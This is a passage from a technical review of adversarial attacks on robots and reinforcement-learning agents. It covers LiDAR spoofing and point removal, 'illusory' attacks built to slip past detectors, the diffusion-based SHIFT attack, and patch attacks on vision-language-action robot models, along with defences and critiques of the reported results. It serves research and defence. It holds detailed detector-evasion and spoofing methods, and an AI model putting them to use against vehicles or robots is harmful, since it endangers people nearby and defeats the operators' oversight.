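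An attacker can shine a laser at a robot's range sensor without tampering with the robot's data or the objects around it. An injection attack adds points where there is no object, while a removal attack makes real points disappear. *You Can't See Me* (2022) removed points by making the sensor's own filtering discard real reflections. Removal resembles the blanked observations in the team attack by Lee and colleagues, but it hides a whole sector of the view.

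The first attacks could place false points only farther away than the attacker's device. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) credits later researchers with placing them closer to the victim than the device, where a false obstacle is more likely to make a car brake. The 2019 attack also had to get past the software that recognises objects in the point cloud. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the attack's designers optimised the false points against that software and produced an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo driving system. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports a claimed success rate of 75%.

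The number of points an attacker can control has since grown. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports that the first injection attacks added a few hundred points, while the strongest could falsify about 7,000, or 99% of those within an 83-degree angle. The strongest removal attack erased almost all points within an 80-degree angle.

Those tests used stationary sensors at most 10 metres away. A moving vehicle is much harder to attack because the attacker has to keep the laser on a small, moving sensor. In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues found in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that no earlier physical test had involved a vehicle passing the attacker at more than 5 km/h or a distance of more than 15 metres. They built a roadside system that could track a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from 110 metres away.

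At that speed, their removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they give as its braking distance. A car takes about 5.4 seconds to cover the 90 metres before that point. Injection at the same speed produced at least 1,000 false points, far fewer than the 7,000 achieved on a stationary sensor, though the equipment also differed.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a car controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The car failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into a mock car. This is the strongest evidence that a false range reading can cause physical harm, but the car was moving slowly. According to their project page, they ran the removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, to avoid damage and keep people safe. The high-speed tests show that the attack can remove points from a fast car's scan, and the crash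 shows how a driving system may respond to missing points, but no single test showed both. Their scenario also assumes a straight, flat road and a sensor at a known height.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes these attacks as hard to sustain against moving targets because they require precise aim and continuous contact with the sensor. Its own attack activates malicious software already inside the sensor, a kind of hidden trigger.

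False points can also mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots locate themselves by matching each new scan with a map or earlier scans, so a distorted scan can shift the position estimate and everything the robot plans from it. *SLAMSpoof* scores how vulnerable this matching is to false points and uses the scores to guide the attack. It reports what it describes as the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. Places with many distinctive features offered some protection against the attack, but *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made it work in cities and indoors as well by changing the shape and timing of the false points.

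### Defences for range sensors

Newer sensors have two features that help. One varies the timing of the laser pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on knowing where the sensor will scan next. The other, pulse fingerprinting, gives the sensor's pulses a recognisable pattern so that it can reject other light. Fingerprinting greatly weakened the strongest earlier removal attack. Sato and colleagues then designed a gray-box version, which used partial knowledge of the sensor's scan. It removed over 96% of points despite fingerprinting, but only within a region 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. At 20 metres, that region is about 7 metres wide, enough to hide a car. More elaborate fingerprints would either require more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or shorten the sensor's range.

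Another approach is to check whether a scan is physically plausible. A solid object should stop laser pulses from reaching anything behind it, so a false car with clear reflections from the road behind it would be suspicious. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* considers jamming, which floods the sensor with light, easy to detect because it also causes abrupt changes in the density of points. But detecting an attack doesn't restore the missing view. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that a badly jammed point cloud is close to random noise and holds too little information to recover the scene, and that earlier countermeasures could still leave a car unable to detect pedestrians. Its method instead reconstructs the scene from the full waveform, which records the light reaching the sensor in more detail than the point cloud does.

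A robot can also compare its LiDAR with other sensors. Researchers proposed using several LiDARs with overlapping views as early as 2017, but according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, they acknowledged that none of their proposals met all the requirements for a practical defence. The comparison helps only if the robot gives the other sensors enough weight. A camera that correctly shows the car ahead is of little use if the software gives more weight to an empty LiDAR scan. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces how sensor attacks lead to accidents, lists LiDAR's dominance in the combined estimate as a condition for removed points to cause a collision and for a false position to cause drifting.

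Nagata and colleagues compare the robot's LiDAR position with readings from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and aren't affected by an outside laser. They report that this comparison accurately detected LiDAR spoofing, including their own attack, and reduced the resulting position error. Inertial estimates build up errors over time, so an attacker who shifted the LiDAR position slowly enough might go unnoticed. The defence also checks only the robot's own movement. If an attacker removes a parked car from the scan without changing the position estimate, the LiDAR and inertial data will still match, so the defence won't detect the attack before the robot hits the car.

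## 2022 to 2025: false views that fit what the agent has already seen

When a robot moves one cell to the right, 20 of the 25 cells in its new window also appeared in the old window, one column further right. A robot that remembers the old window can check whether those 20 cells still show the same obstacles. Most attacks that rewrite the robot's input would fail this check because they compute each false view separately. A faint wall in one window may be gone in the next, and a false obstacle written into a fixed entry of the window moves with the robot.

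Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) described detectability in *Illusory Attacks* as a common weakness of earlier attacks, because an operator who notices an attack can stop the robot. They tested a learned attack of the SA-MDP kind against an automatic detector. Even at the smaller of two perturbation budgets, the detector flagged between 76% and 100% of attacked runs, depending on the task. They then looked for attacks that do as much harm as possible while keeping the victim's experience close to normal.

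### A limit on how unusual a run may look

Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the victim goes through a particular sequence $\tau$ of observations and actions in a normal run, and $P_\nu(\tau)$ the probability of the same sequence when the attacker follows rule $\nu$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\nu)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\log\frac{P(\tau)}{P_\nu(\tau)} .$$

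It is zero when every sequence is equally likely with and without the attack, and it grows when the attack makes ordinary sequences rare. An illusory attack solves

$$\min_\nu\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\nu)\le\kappa .$$

(Franzmeyer and colleagues call the limit $\epsilon$. The letter $\kappa$ keeps it apart from the perturbation budget.)

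The limit restricts every possible test on the victim's observations and actions. If a test raises a false alarm in a fraction $f$ of normal runs and detects a fraction $d$ of attacked ones, then

$$f\log\frac{f}{d}+(1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{1-d}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\nu).$$

If the divergence is 0.1 (using natural logarithms) and the false-alarm rate is 3%, no test can detect more than about 17% of attacked runs. The divergences of independent runs add up, so the limit rises to about 69% if the victim examines ten runs together. When the divergence is exactly zero, $d$ equals $f$, and no amount of data makes a test better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

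To stay within the limit, the attacker must remember what it has already shown. An SA-MDP attacker chooses its report from the current state alone, but an illusory attacker also uses the victim's whole history of observations and actions. Training adds a penalty for the divergence to the attacker's objective, raises the penalty when the divergence exceeds $\kappa$, and lowers it otherwise. The divergence between whole runs is hard to estimate, so in the larger tasks Franzmeyer and colleagues instead penalised the squared distance between each false observation and the one that should follow from the previous false observation and the victim's action. The attacker needs to know the world's dynamics to compute this distance.

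### Two aisles that produce the same views

Suppose a robot starts at a junction with an aisle on either side. On half of the boards, an obstacle blocks the left aisle two cells from the junction, and the right aisle leads to the goal. The other boards are mirror images. The attacker reads the robot's first window and shows the robot the mirror image instead, including the goal hint. After each move, the attacker shows the window that the robot would receive on the mirrored board.

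If the left aisle is blocked, the attacker shows the robot a blocked right aisle, so the robot goes left. The obstacle stops it after one cell, but its windows show it travelling along an open aisle to the goal. The two kinds of board are equally common, so each sequence of windows occurs in half of all runs, with or without the attacker. A test that raises an alarm for one of the sequences will therefore do so equally often whether or not the attacker is there. The robot can't detect the attacker even if it has a longer memory or knows exactly how the attacker works.

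The attack is weaker when the boards are not equally common. If the left aisle is blocked on 80% of boards, an attacker who always reports the mirror image makes it look blocked in only 20% of runs, and someone who compared enough runs would notice. To keep the normal frequencies, the attacker can lie on every board of the rarer kind but on only a quarter of the others. The robot then goes the wrong way in 40% of runs instead of all of them. For two situations with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, an undetectable attacker can misreport at most a fraction $2\min(p,1-p)$ of runs, which is 2% when one situation occurs 99% of the time.

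Franzmeyer and colleagues use an example with two starting states, of probability 1/3 and 2/3, to show how staying undetectable limits an attacker. An attacker who ignores detection lowers the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0, while an undetectable one can lower it only to 1/6.

### Information from outside the false view

The robot in the aisle needs a reading that differs between the two cases and is outside the attacker's control. For example, its wheels may stall against the obstacle, a teammate may see it standing still, or a sensor at the goal may fail to register its arrival. One genuine window would also be enough. Franzmeyer and colleagues exclude one such source by assuming the victim receives no separate reward signal during deployment.

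Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, list several ways to create a difference deliberately. One is a watermark, a small secret variation in the commands. If an attacker replays old sensor recordings, the recordings won't show the effect of the new variation. In the aisle, though, the attacker reads every move and simulates its effect, so its false windows would show the correct effect.

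An attacker with an imperfect simulation is easier to expose. Rani and Franceschetti's detector compares the value that the agent expects from each action with the reward it receives and the value of the state it then appears to reach. The differences should average out to nearly zero in normal operation. The detector is guaranteed to find attacks without false alarms, with high probability after enough observations, only if

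$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,e ,$$

where $e$ is an upper bound on the error in the agent's own value estimates. $\Phi$ is the smallest effect, over all states and actions, that the attacker's modelling errors have on the predicted value. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $e=1$, every such effect must exceed 3.8 points. An attacker who has learned the dynamics perfectly has $\Phi=0$, so the guarantee never applies. The result covers tasks with a finite number of fully observed states, and a robot with a local view would find it harder to learn accurate values in the first place.

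An attacker who can also alter the commands can keep the false view consistent even more easily. By mirroring both the commands and the sensor readings, the attacker can make a robot move in the wrong direction while its controller sees normal motion. Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, demonstrated this on a real industrial arm with six joints. They scaled, reflected and sheared its path, and the error that the controller observed stayed similar to that of a normal run. *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (2024) extends the idea to mobile robots. Both attacks assume a more powerful attacker than one who changes only observations.

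### How much harm hidden attacks did

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and moving a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) or a one-legged body (Hopper) forward. The detector had learned from normal runs how observations usually follow one another. It added up signs of abnormality over time and raised an alarm when the total grew too large, with a threshold that gave false alarms in about 3% of normal runs. Each cell of the table gives the victim's average reward, followed by the share of runs that the detector flagged:

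| Task | No attack | SA-MDP attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The two learned attacks had the larger budget of 0.2, a limit on the combined size of the changes. The illusory attack avoided nearly every alarm while doing almost all of the SA-MDP attack's damage on CartPole and about two thirds to 70% of it on the other tasks.

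The perfect attack had no such budget and needed no training. The starting positions in these tasks are symmetric, so the attacker reported the mirror image of the true start and simulated everything after that, as in the aisle example. The attacker no longer needed the true state after the first step. It did not search for the most harmful undetectable attack, which may be why the Hopper lost only 29% of its reward.

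The learned attack's low detection rates do not show that other detectors would miss it, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the attack's limit to the sensitivity of the detector they then tested it on. In HalfCheetah, that detector flagged no attacked runs but 3.1% of normal ones, so the two kinds of run cannot have been statistically identical, and another detector might pick up the difference.

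They also ran a small study with ten graduate-level students, who watched an introductory video of a normal run and then judged whether 42 short clips of the pendulum and CartPole showed the same system. The students marked 81% of the clips with SA-MDP attacks as different, compared with 32% of those with illusory attacks and 34% of the normal clips. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points between the normal and illusory clips. The separate percentages published for the pendulum and for CartPole are all multiples of 1/54, which suggests that they come from nine students, not ten, with six clips of each kind.

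### SHIFT: changing what the image shows

Franzmeyer and colleagues worked with short lists of numbers, and their method does not scale to images, according to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2025). This paper introduced an attack called SHIFT, whose designers argue that attacks that limit the change to each pixel barely alter an image's meaning. In their driving example, PGD with a limit of 15/255 adds visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they are, so a defence that removes the noise can recover the scene.

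SHIFT generates a new image instead. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. The designers trained the model on normal runs to produce a plausible next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During the attack, they steer each step in two ways:

- They lower $Q(s_t,\pi(\tilde s_t))$, the value in the true state $s_t$ of the action that the victim would take after seeing the false frame $\tilde s_t$.
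- They use a second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, to push the image back toward something realistic.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on what really happened, and might remove a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate view of a crossing. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on the false frames the victim has already seen, and might give a car the view from past the crossing when the crossing is still ahead. Both require the attacker to know the true state, the victim's policy and its defences.

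The designers tested SHIFT on agents with five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train the policy to withstand perturbations, while DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to estimate the true view from what the agent has seen. The table gives average rewards over ten runs with an attack at every step:

| Victim | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Doom, SHIFT-O | Doom, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
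|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN, no attack | 34.1 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Plain DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | −354 | −318 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | −375 | −337 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | −300 | −310 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | −335 | −336 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | −116 | −303 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | −185 | −302 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

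None of the defences worked well, although four of the five defended agents kept more than half of the normal Freeway score under SHIFT-O. The two diffusion defences worked better against SHIFT-O than against SHIFT-I in every paired comparison. They rely on the agent's earlier views, and SHIFT-I falsifies those as well as the current one.

SHIFT-O also had to attack often to work well. When it altered only a quarter of the frames in Doom, four of the five defended agents kept more than 80% of the normal score. SHIFT-I did far more damage at the same nominal rate, but it had to keep generating false frames between the steered ones to keep the false view consistent, so the victim never got a true view.

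The claim about small pixel changes is best supported for defended agents. PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced an undefended Pong player trained with PPO to the worst possible score, −21, without changing the meaning of the image. When defended with DMBP, the same player scored 20.8 under PGD but −12.3 under SHIFT-O and −20.0 under SHIFT-I.

### How well SHIFT hides

Two detectors that measured how much the image changed between consecutive Freeway frames missed both versions of SHIFT. They also missed PGD at 1/255 and a one-degree rotation of the screen, so evading them was not a demanding test. A third detector was built to identify images made by diffusion models. It recognised over 95% of ordinary generated frames but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's, perhaps because the steering changes the traces it detects. Its training data included no examples of SHIFT.

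A better detector could compare the view with the agent's own actions. SHIFT-I ignores the victim's last action when it generates an attacking frame, which gives it more freedom to mislead. If the agent steers left but the false frame shows the road as if it had gone straight, an agent that remembers its action could notice the mismatch. The model also uses only four earlier frames, so it may contradict something the agent saw before them. A strictly illusory attack would have to avoid both inconsistencies.

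According to the SHIFT paper, existing attacks do well on only two of three conflicting goals, which are changing the meaning of the view, fitting the agent's history and staying close to the true scene. SHIFT-O may make a pedestrian vanish between frames, while SHIFT-I drifts so far from reality that one true frame would reveal the attack. Speed is another obstacle, because SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds per frame and Pong leaves only 67 milliseconds between decisions. The paper nonetheless describes SHIFT as fast enough for real-time use.

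### What a narrow view changes

An agent with a narrow view can check less of what it sees against what it saw before. If it sees a full 8 by 8 board, it can compare all 64 cells at every step, and a robot that suddenly appeared in the middle would be obviously false. With a 5 by 5 window, it can compare only 20 cells after each move, and it is normal for a robot to appear at the edge. Once the cells it first saw have left the window, the attacker can show almost anything, as long as the agent never returns or doesn't remember what was there.

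The same uncertainty gives a perfect illusory attack more options. The attacker can swap only situations that the victim would find believable, and a victim with a local view would find more situations believable.

But the need for consistency also limits the attacker. A false wall has to stay in the same place on the map. Hiding a real wall is harder, because the robot will stop when it hits the wall. The attacker must then show a believable reason for the stop or pretend that the robot kept moving, and from then on it must simulate everything the robot would see. Each type of content must also appear in new cells as often as it would on real boards. If other robots are nearby, the attacker has to simulate their behaviour too.

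Some consistency over time may make an attack more effective even when nobody is checking for it. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which combines its earlier camera frames into an internal memory. On a simulated walker, an older attack that computed the noise for each frame separately lowered the reward by only 1.8%. One fixed noise pattern lowered it by 23%, and their own attack, whose noise changes slowly over time, lowered it by 26%. Repeated errors seem to build up in the agent's memory, while isolated ones fade. Slowly changing noise can still be inconsistent with the world, so these results aren't evidence that an illusory attack would do equally well.

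The clearest evidence for truly partial views comes from two of the SHIFT tests, Doom and AirSim, where the agent sees through a first-person camera. Apart from one test on a simulated highway, the other SHIFT tests showed the agent whole Atari screens, one frame at a time. A single frame hides the direction of a moving ball but leaves nothing out of sight. In all four of Franzmeyer and colleagues' tasks, the victim saw the full state. None of these experiments varied the width of the view while keeping the task and the attack the same, so they can't show whether a narrower view helps the attacker more than the need for consistency hinders it.

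## 2019 to 2026: attackers who see or control only part of the input

Most of the attacks described so far need the true state or the victim's network weights. Several groups have measured how much damage an attacker still does when they restrict what it can see or alter.

### A network intruder with part of the map

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) simulated a network of 100 machines and 172 links. An intruder starts from a few compromised machines and tries to reach a critical server. The victim is a learned defender that can isolate and patch a machine, reconnect one, move the server, or do nothing at each step. Its input covers the whole network, with one bit per machine (compromised or not) and one per link (up or down). The intruder knows only 34 machines and 46 links in one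 setup, and 51 machines and 80 links in the other.

The intruder poisons the defender's training, which means that it falsifies some of the readings from which the defender learns. Let $a'$ be the best action in the next state $s'$. The intruder looks for the false readings $\delta$ that make this action look worst:

$$\min_\delta\; Q(s'+\delta,a').$$

Each reading is a single bit, so small gradient steps don't work. The intruder instead flips one machine's bit at a time, measures the effect on $Q$, and keeps the flips that lower $Q$ most. It can't run the defender's network, so it computes $Q$ with a substitute network it trained on its part of the map.

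At each step, the intruder can make at most two healthy machines look compromised and at most two compromised ones look healthy. It must choose the healthy machines from a list of at most eight and the compromised ones from a list of at most two. Han and colleagues filled these lists by first running the attack without restrictions and picking the machines it targeted most often, so a real intruder would need a similar trial run.

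With 51 known machines and the longest lists, the intruder took the server in almost every run. The substitute was a variant of DQN, but the false readings chosen with it also misled defenders trained with A3C. The intruder generally did more damage when it knew more of the network. Han and colleagues attribute this to the substitute resembling the real defender more closely. But the intruder can move only along links it knows, so knowing more of the network also gives it more routes. Even without poisoning, the best defence saves 92 machines in the first setup and 82 in the second. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the extra damage came from better-chosen false readings.

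Their defence, called inversion, runs the same search in reverse. The defender takes the action that looks best in the reported state and flips the bits that raise that action's value most. It doesn't know which machines the intruder can see, so it searches all 100, and it has to guess how many readings are false. Against an intruder who falsified two readings of each kind, guesses of one, two and three all helped, reducing the share of runs in which the intruder took the server from almost 100% to under 30% on average. Without an attack, the defence usually did no harm, though it slowed training considerably.

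As Han and colleagues write the algorithm, the defender works out the best action from the reported state, which the intruder may already have falsified. If the false state changes which action looks best, the correction makes the wrong action look even better. This can't have happened too often in their runs, but they did not test an intruder who knew about the defence and tried to cause this error.

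### Attacking opponents that are out of sight

An attacker that plays in the same game can harm its victims without altering any sensor. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied attackers that act only through their own moves, while the victims receive true observations. In their model the victims see the whole state and the attacker sees only part of it, which reverses the usual roles.

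Ma and colleagues used two simulated chase games in which the attacker controls the faster prey and the victims are predators with fixed, trained policies. They limited what the prey could see by hiding each predator with a given probability, hiding predators beyond a given distance, or hiding any that were inside a forest.

SUB-PLAY trains a separate prey policy for each number of visible predators, because a single policy would have to handle very different situations, from all predators in view to none. With $N$ predators, this requires $N+1$ policies, and a prey switches policy whenever the number in view changes. But some policies get little training. In one test with three predators, a prey saw none of them in 4% of steps, one in 8%, two in 24% and all three in 65%.

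SUB-PLAY therefore copies experience between the policies. Let $f_k$ be the share of steps with $k$ predators in view, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of these shares. If $f_k$ is at most 0.5, experience gathered with $j$ predators in view also goes to the policy for $k$ predators with probability

$$p_{j\to k}=\big(0.5-f_k+\sigma\big)^{|j-k|/\sqrt{N+1}},$$

capped at 1. If $f_k$ is above 0.5, $\sigma$ alone replaces the expression in brackets. In the test above, $\sigma$ is about 0.24. The policy for no visible predators would get about 84% of the experience from steps with one predator in view and 59% from steps with three. The policy for three visible predators already has plenty, and would get only about 12% of the experience from steps with none.

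The table shows how often three predators caught the prey in games with two prey. Ordinary prey keep a fixed speed and direction and turn at random after collisions.

| What the prey can see | Ordinary prey | One trained policy | Separate policies, no sharing | Full SUB-PLAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each predator hidden 25% of the time | 90.0% | 78.2% | 83.0% | 57.9% |
| Each predator hidden 50% of the time | 91.8% | 72.7% | 75.9% | 58.3% |
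| Predators within a distance of 0.5 | 94.2% | 72.8% | 76.5% | 56.3% |
| Predators within a distance of 2.0 | 92.0% | 67.0% | 70.8% | 58.9% |
| Predators outside the forest | 83.7% | 71.8% | 83.5% | 48.9% |

Splitting the policy without sharing experience made the attack less effective in every reported comparison. The full method also keeps the best version of each policy found during training, which accounts for part of its lead. Across all team sizes and both training algorithms, SUB-PLAY cut the predators' performance, measured by catches and collisions combined, to between 52% and 59% of its level against ordinary prey. Ordinary prey are a weak baseline, so the single trained policy is a more informative comparison.

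Limiting the attacker's sight made surprisingly little difference in SUB-PLAY, where the attacker controls the prey in a predator-prey game. The predators caught the prey in 62.6% of games when it could always see them and in 63.8% when it never could. The prey had learned to flee to the edge of the map at top speed and stay there, which takes little knowledge of where the predators are. A game in which the attacker has to block or surround someone would be a harder test of limited sight.

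SUB-PLAY's attack seems to exploit patterns in the particular policies it trained against, rather than simply making the prey better at escaping. Against predators that follow simple rules, its prey did slightly worse than ordinary prey, getting caught in 30.7% of games instead of 26.1% when each predator was hidden 25% of the time.

Training the attacker took about 2.4% of the time needed to train the predators. Ma and colleagues tried three defences. Retraining the predators against the attack for five rounds did not stop it, and continual small updates to their policies helped only a little. Switching among several predator policies had almost no effect if the attacker had trained against all of them. If it had trained against a third of them, switching made the attack anywhere from 43% less effective to 10% more effective, depending on the setting.

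### Making teammates disagree

Attackers who alter observations usually search for a harmful action to induce in the victim, which requires access to the victim's network or a substitute. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) skip this search in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They instead try to make teammates see the world differently, assuming that a team that disagrees about what it sees will cooperate badly.

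The Align attack reads and alters the observations of every agent but has no access to their actions, rewards or networks. The attacker first records observations without interfering, and trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. The prediction error is

$$J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f(o_{-i})-o_i\big\|^2 .$$

A low error means the observations agree. During the attack, PGD searches for perturbations within the budget that maximize $J$. Suppose two robots both see an object at position 0.5, and $f$ has learned that their readings match. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can report the object at 0.6 to one robot and at 0.4 to the other. The attacker never predicts what either robot will do.

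This attacker doesn't know the robots' policies but may still see much of the board. If it read the windows of all four robots on the 8 by 8 board, it would receive up to 100 cell readings for 64 cells, though the windows would overlap and seldom cover every cell.

The Hadamard attack can't read anything. It adds perturbations that point in different directions for different agents. For four agents with four inputs each, they could be

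$$\delta=\epsilon\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with one row per agent. Any two rows agree in half of their entries and differ in the other half, so they are at right angles to each other. (Exactly opposite directions would be possible only for two agents.) The construction works for lengths that are powers of two, and the attacker leaves the remaining inputs alone. It alters 64 of the 71 numbers that a warehouse robot receives in one task, but only 8 of the 15 in some of the smaller tasks.

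Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks, with 50 runs per setting. Agents see the full state in four tasks and only part of it in the other 18. In the foraging tasks, agents collect food on a grid.

| Tasks | What each agent sees | Align | Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 foraging | The whole grid | Effective | Effective |
| 6 foraging | One or two cells in each direction | Effective | As good as Align or better in most tasks |
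| 6 warehouse | A 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 window | Effective | Better than Align with the smallest window, with a narrowing gap as the window grew |
| 6 StarCraft | Each unit's surroundings | Consistently effective | Little better than random noise in several games |

Both attacks did much more harm in foraging tasks where all agents had to surround the food together, which supports the idea that the attacks work by disrupting cooperation. The warehouse results show that a victim's narrow view can hinder the attacker. When each robot sees only a 3 by 3 window, one robot's observation contains little information about another's, so $f$ is hard to learn. The Hadamard attack avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on $f$.

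For four of the foraging tasks, Andam and colleagues also report how much longer runs became under the Align attack:

| Foraging task | View | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | Whole grid | 21% | 76% | 193% |
| 8 by 8, joint collection | Whole grid | 30% | 189% | 227% |
| 8 by 8, joint collection | Two cells | 44% | 152% | 171% |
| 10 by 10, joint collection | Two cells | 24% | 69% | 79% |

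The two middle rows differ only in how far the agents see. The attack delayed the agents with the narrower view more than the others at the small budget but less at the larger ones, so these rows give no simple answer on whether limited sight makes a team more vulnerable. The budgets are also large. If inputs run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move an input by half its range.

The Hadamard attack's advantage over random noise may come partly from making larger changes rather than from how it arranges them. Andam and colleagues list four kinds of noise: uniform, normal, exponential, and a kind that changes gradually over time. Uniform noise within the budget shifts an input by $\epsilon/2$ on average, while the Hadamard attack shifts every input it touches by the full $\epsilon$. They don't include noise that chooses $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ by coin toss, which would be a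 fairer comparison because its changes would be as large as the attack's and two agents' coin tosses would also agree about half the time.

A recording of 1,000 steps was enough for Align, and 100,000 steps brought no clear gain. When the attacker could alter only some agents, it picked those whose observations the trained network $f$ predicted best and gave them Hadamard perturbations. Compared with a random choice of victims, this lowered returns by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 in the warehouse and StarCraft tasks. Individual results ranged from a further drop of 58 points to a slight improvement for the team.

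### A patch designed from the first few frames

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as one to put a bottle into a pot, and outputs the movements of a robot arm. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that sees only the first $K$ frames of a run, along with the arm's positions and actions, and then has to commit to one patch that stays in view for the rest of the run. This patch has to work on scenes the attacker hasn't seen, unlike the multi-view patches for navigating robots, which were made from images taken all round an object.

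The attacker places the patch where the model pays most attention in the last of the $K$ frames. It then adjusts the patch's colours to minimise

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{K}\sum_{n}\big\|\hat c_{n,t}-c_{n,t}\big\|^2-12\sum_{t=1}^{K}\cos\big(\hat d_t,d^*\big).$$

- $c_{n,t}$ is the point in frame $t$ on which the model's attention centres for a noun $n$ in the instruction, such as "bottle", and $\hat c_{n,t}$ is the same point once the patch is present. The first sum rewards the attacker for drawing attention away from the right object.
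- $\hat d_t$ is the direction in which the arm would move with the patch in view. To choose the target direction $d^*$, the attacker extends the arm's path so far in 100 random directions and takes the one that bends the path most sharply.

Wang and colleagues use both terms as stand-ins for failure because the attacker can compute them from the early frames. Removing either term lowered the average failure rate at $K=30$ from 81.0% to between 64% and 67%.

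They tested the attack in simulation on OpenVLA, an openly available model, with four groups of ten tasks and 1,000 runs per group. Runs could last between 220 and 520 steps, depending on the group. Three older kinds of patch had the same $K$ frames to work with. The table gives the share of failed runs:

| Task group | Weakest older patch, $K=10$ | New patch, $K=10$ | Best older patch, $K=30$ | New patch, $K=30$ |
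|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 21.1% | 33.4% | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Object | 31.4% | 83.2% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Goal | 28.6% | 47.0% | 59.5% | 72.8% |
| Long | 12.0% | 71.0% | 57.2% | 86.6% |
| Average | 23.3% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 81.0% |

These figures include runs in which the robot would have failed anyway. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the robot fails in simulation without a patch, but the weakest older patches give a rough upper limit. Unless those patches helped the robot, its normal failure rate averaged no more than about 23%, so the new patch caused at least 58 of the 81 percentage points. The limit is least certain for the Long tasks. Only 12% of those runs failed, but a second score, which also counts delays, implies that the successful runs used about 70% of their spare time on average. It's odd for a patch to delay the robot that much yet cause so few failures.

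Waiting for ten frames was often not enough. On the Spatial tasks, the new patch caused failure in 33.4% of runs at $K=10$, slightly below the 35.2% for one of the older patches. Waiting for 40 frames brought no further gain on average, since a longer wait leaves less of the run to disrupt.

Two simple image filters failed as defences. JPEG compression lowered the average failure rate at $K=30$ from 81.0% to only 79.2%, and blurring lowered it to 80.2%. The attack also worked on Hume, a model with a different design, where about 84% of runs failed at $K=30$.

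For the test on a real arm, Wang and colleagues printed an 18 by 18 centimetre patch and mounted it facing the overhead camera. Here they did measure the robot's normal performance, with 50 trials per condition:

| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch | Failure without the patch | Failure with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% | 28% | 88% |
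| Move a tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% | 42% | 92% |

Drops of 60 and 50 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues don't report a trial with a plain card or a random pattern of the same size, so some of each drop may come from having an unfamiliar object in view.

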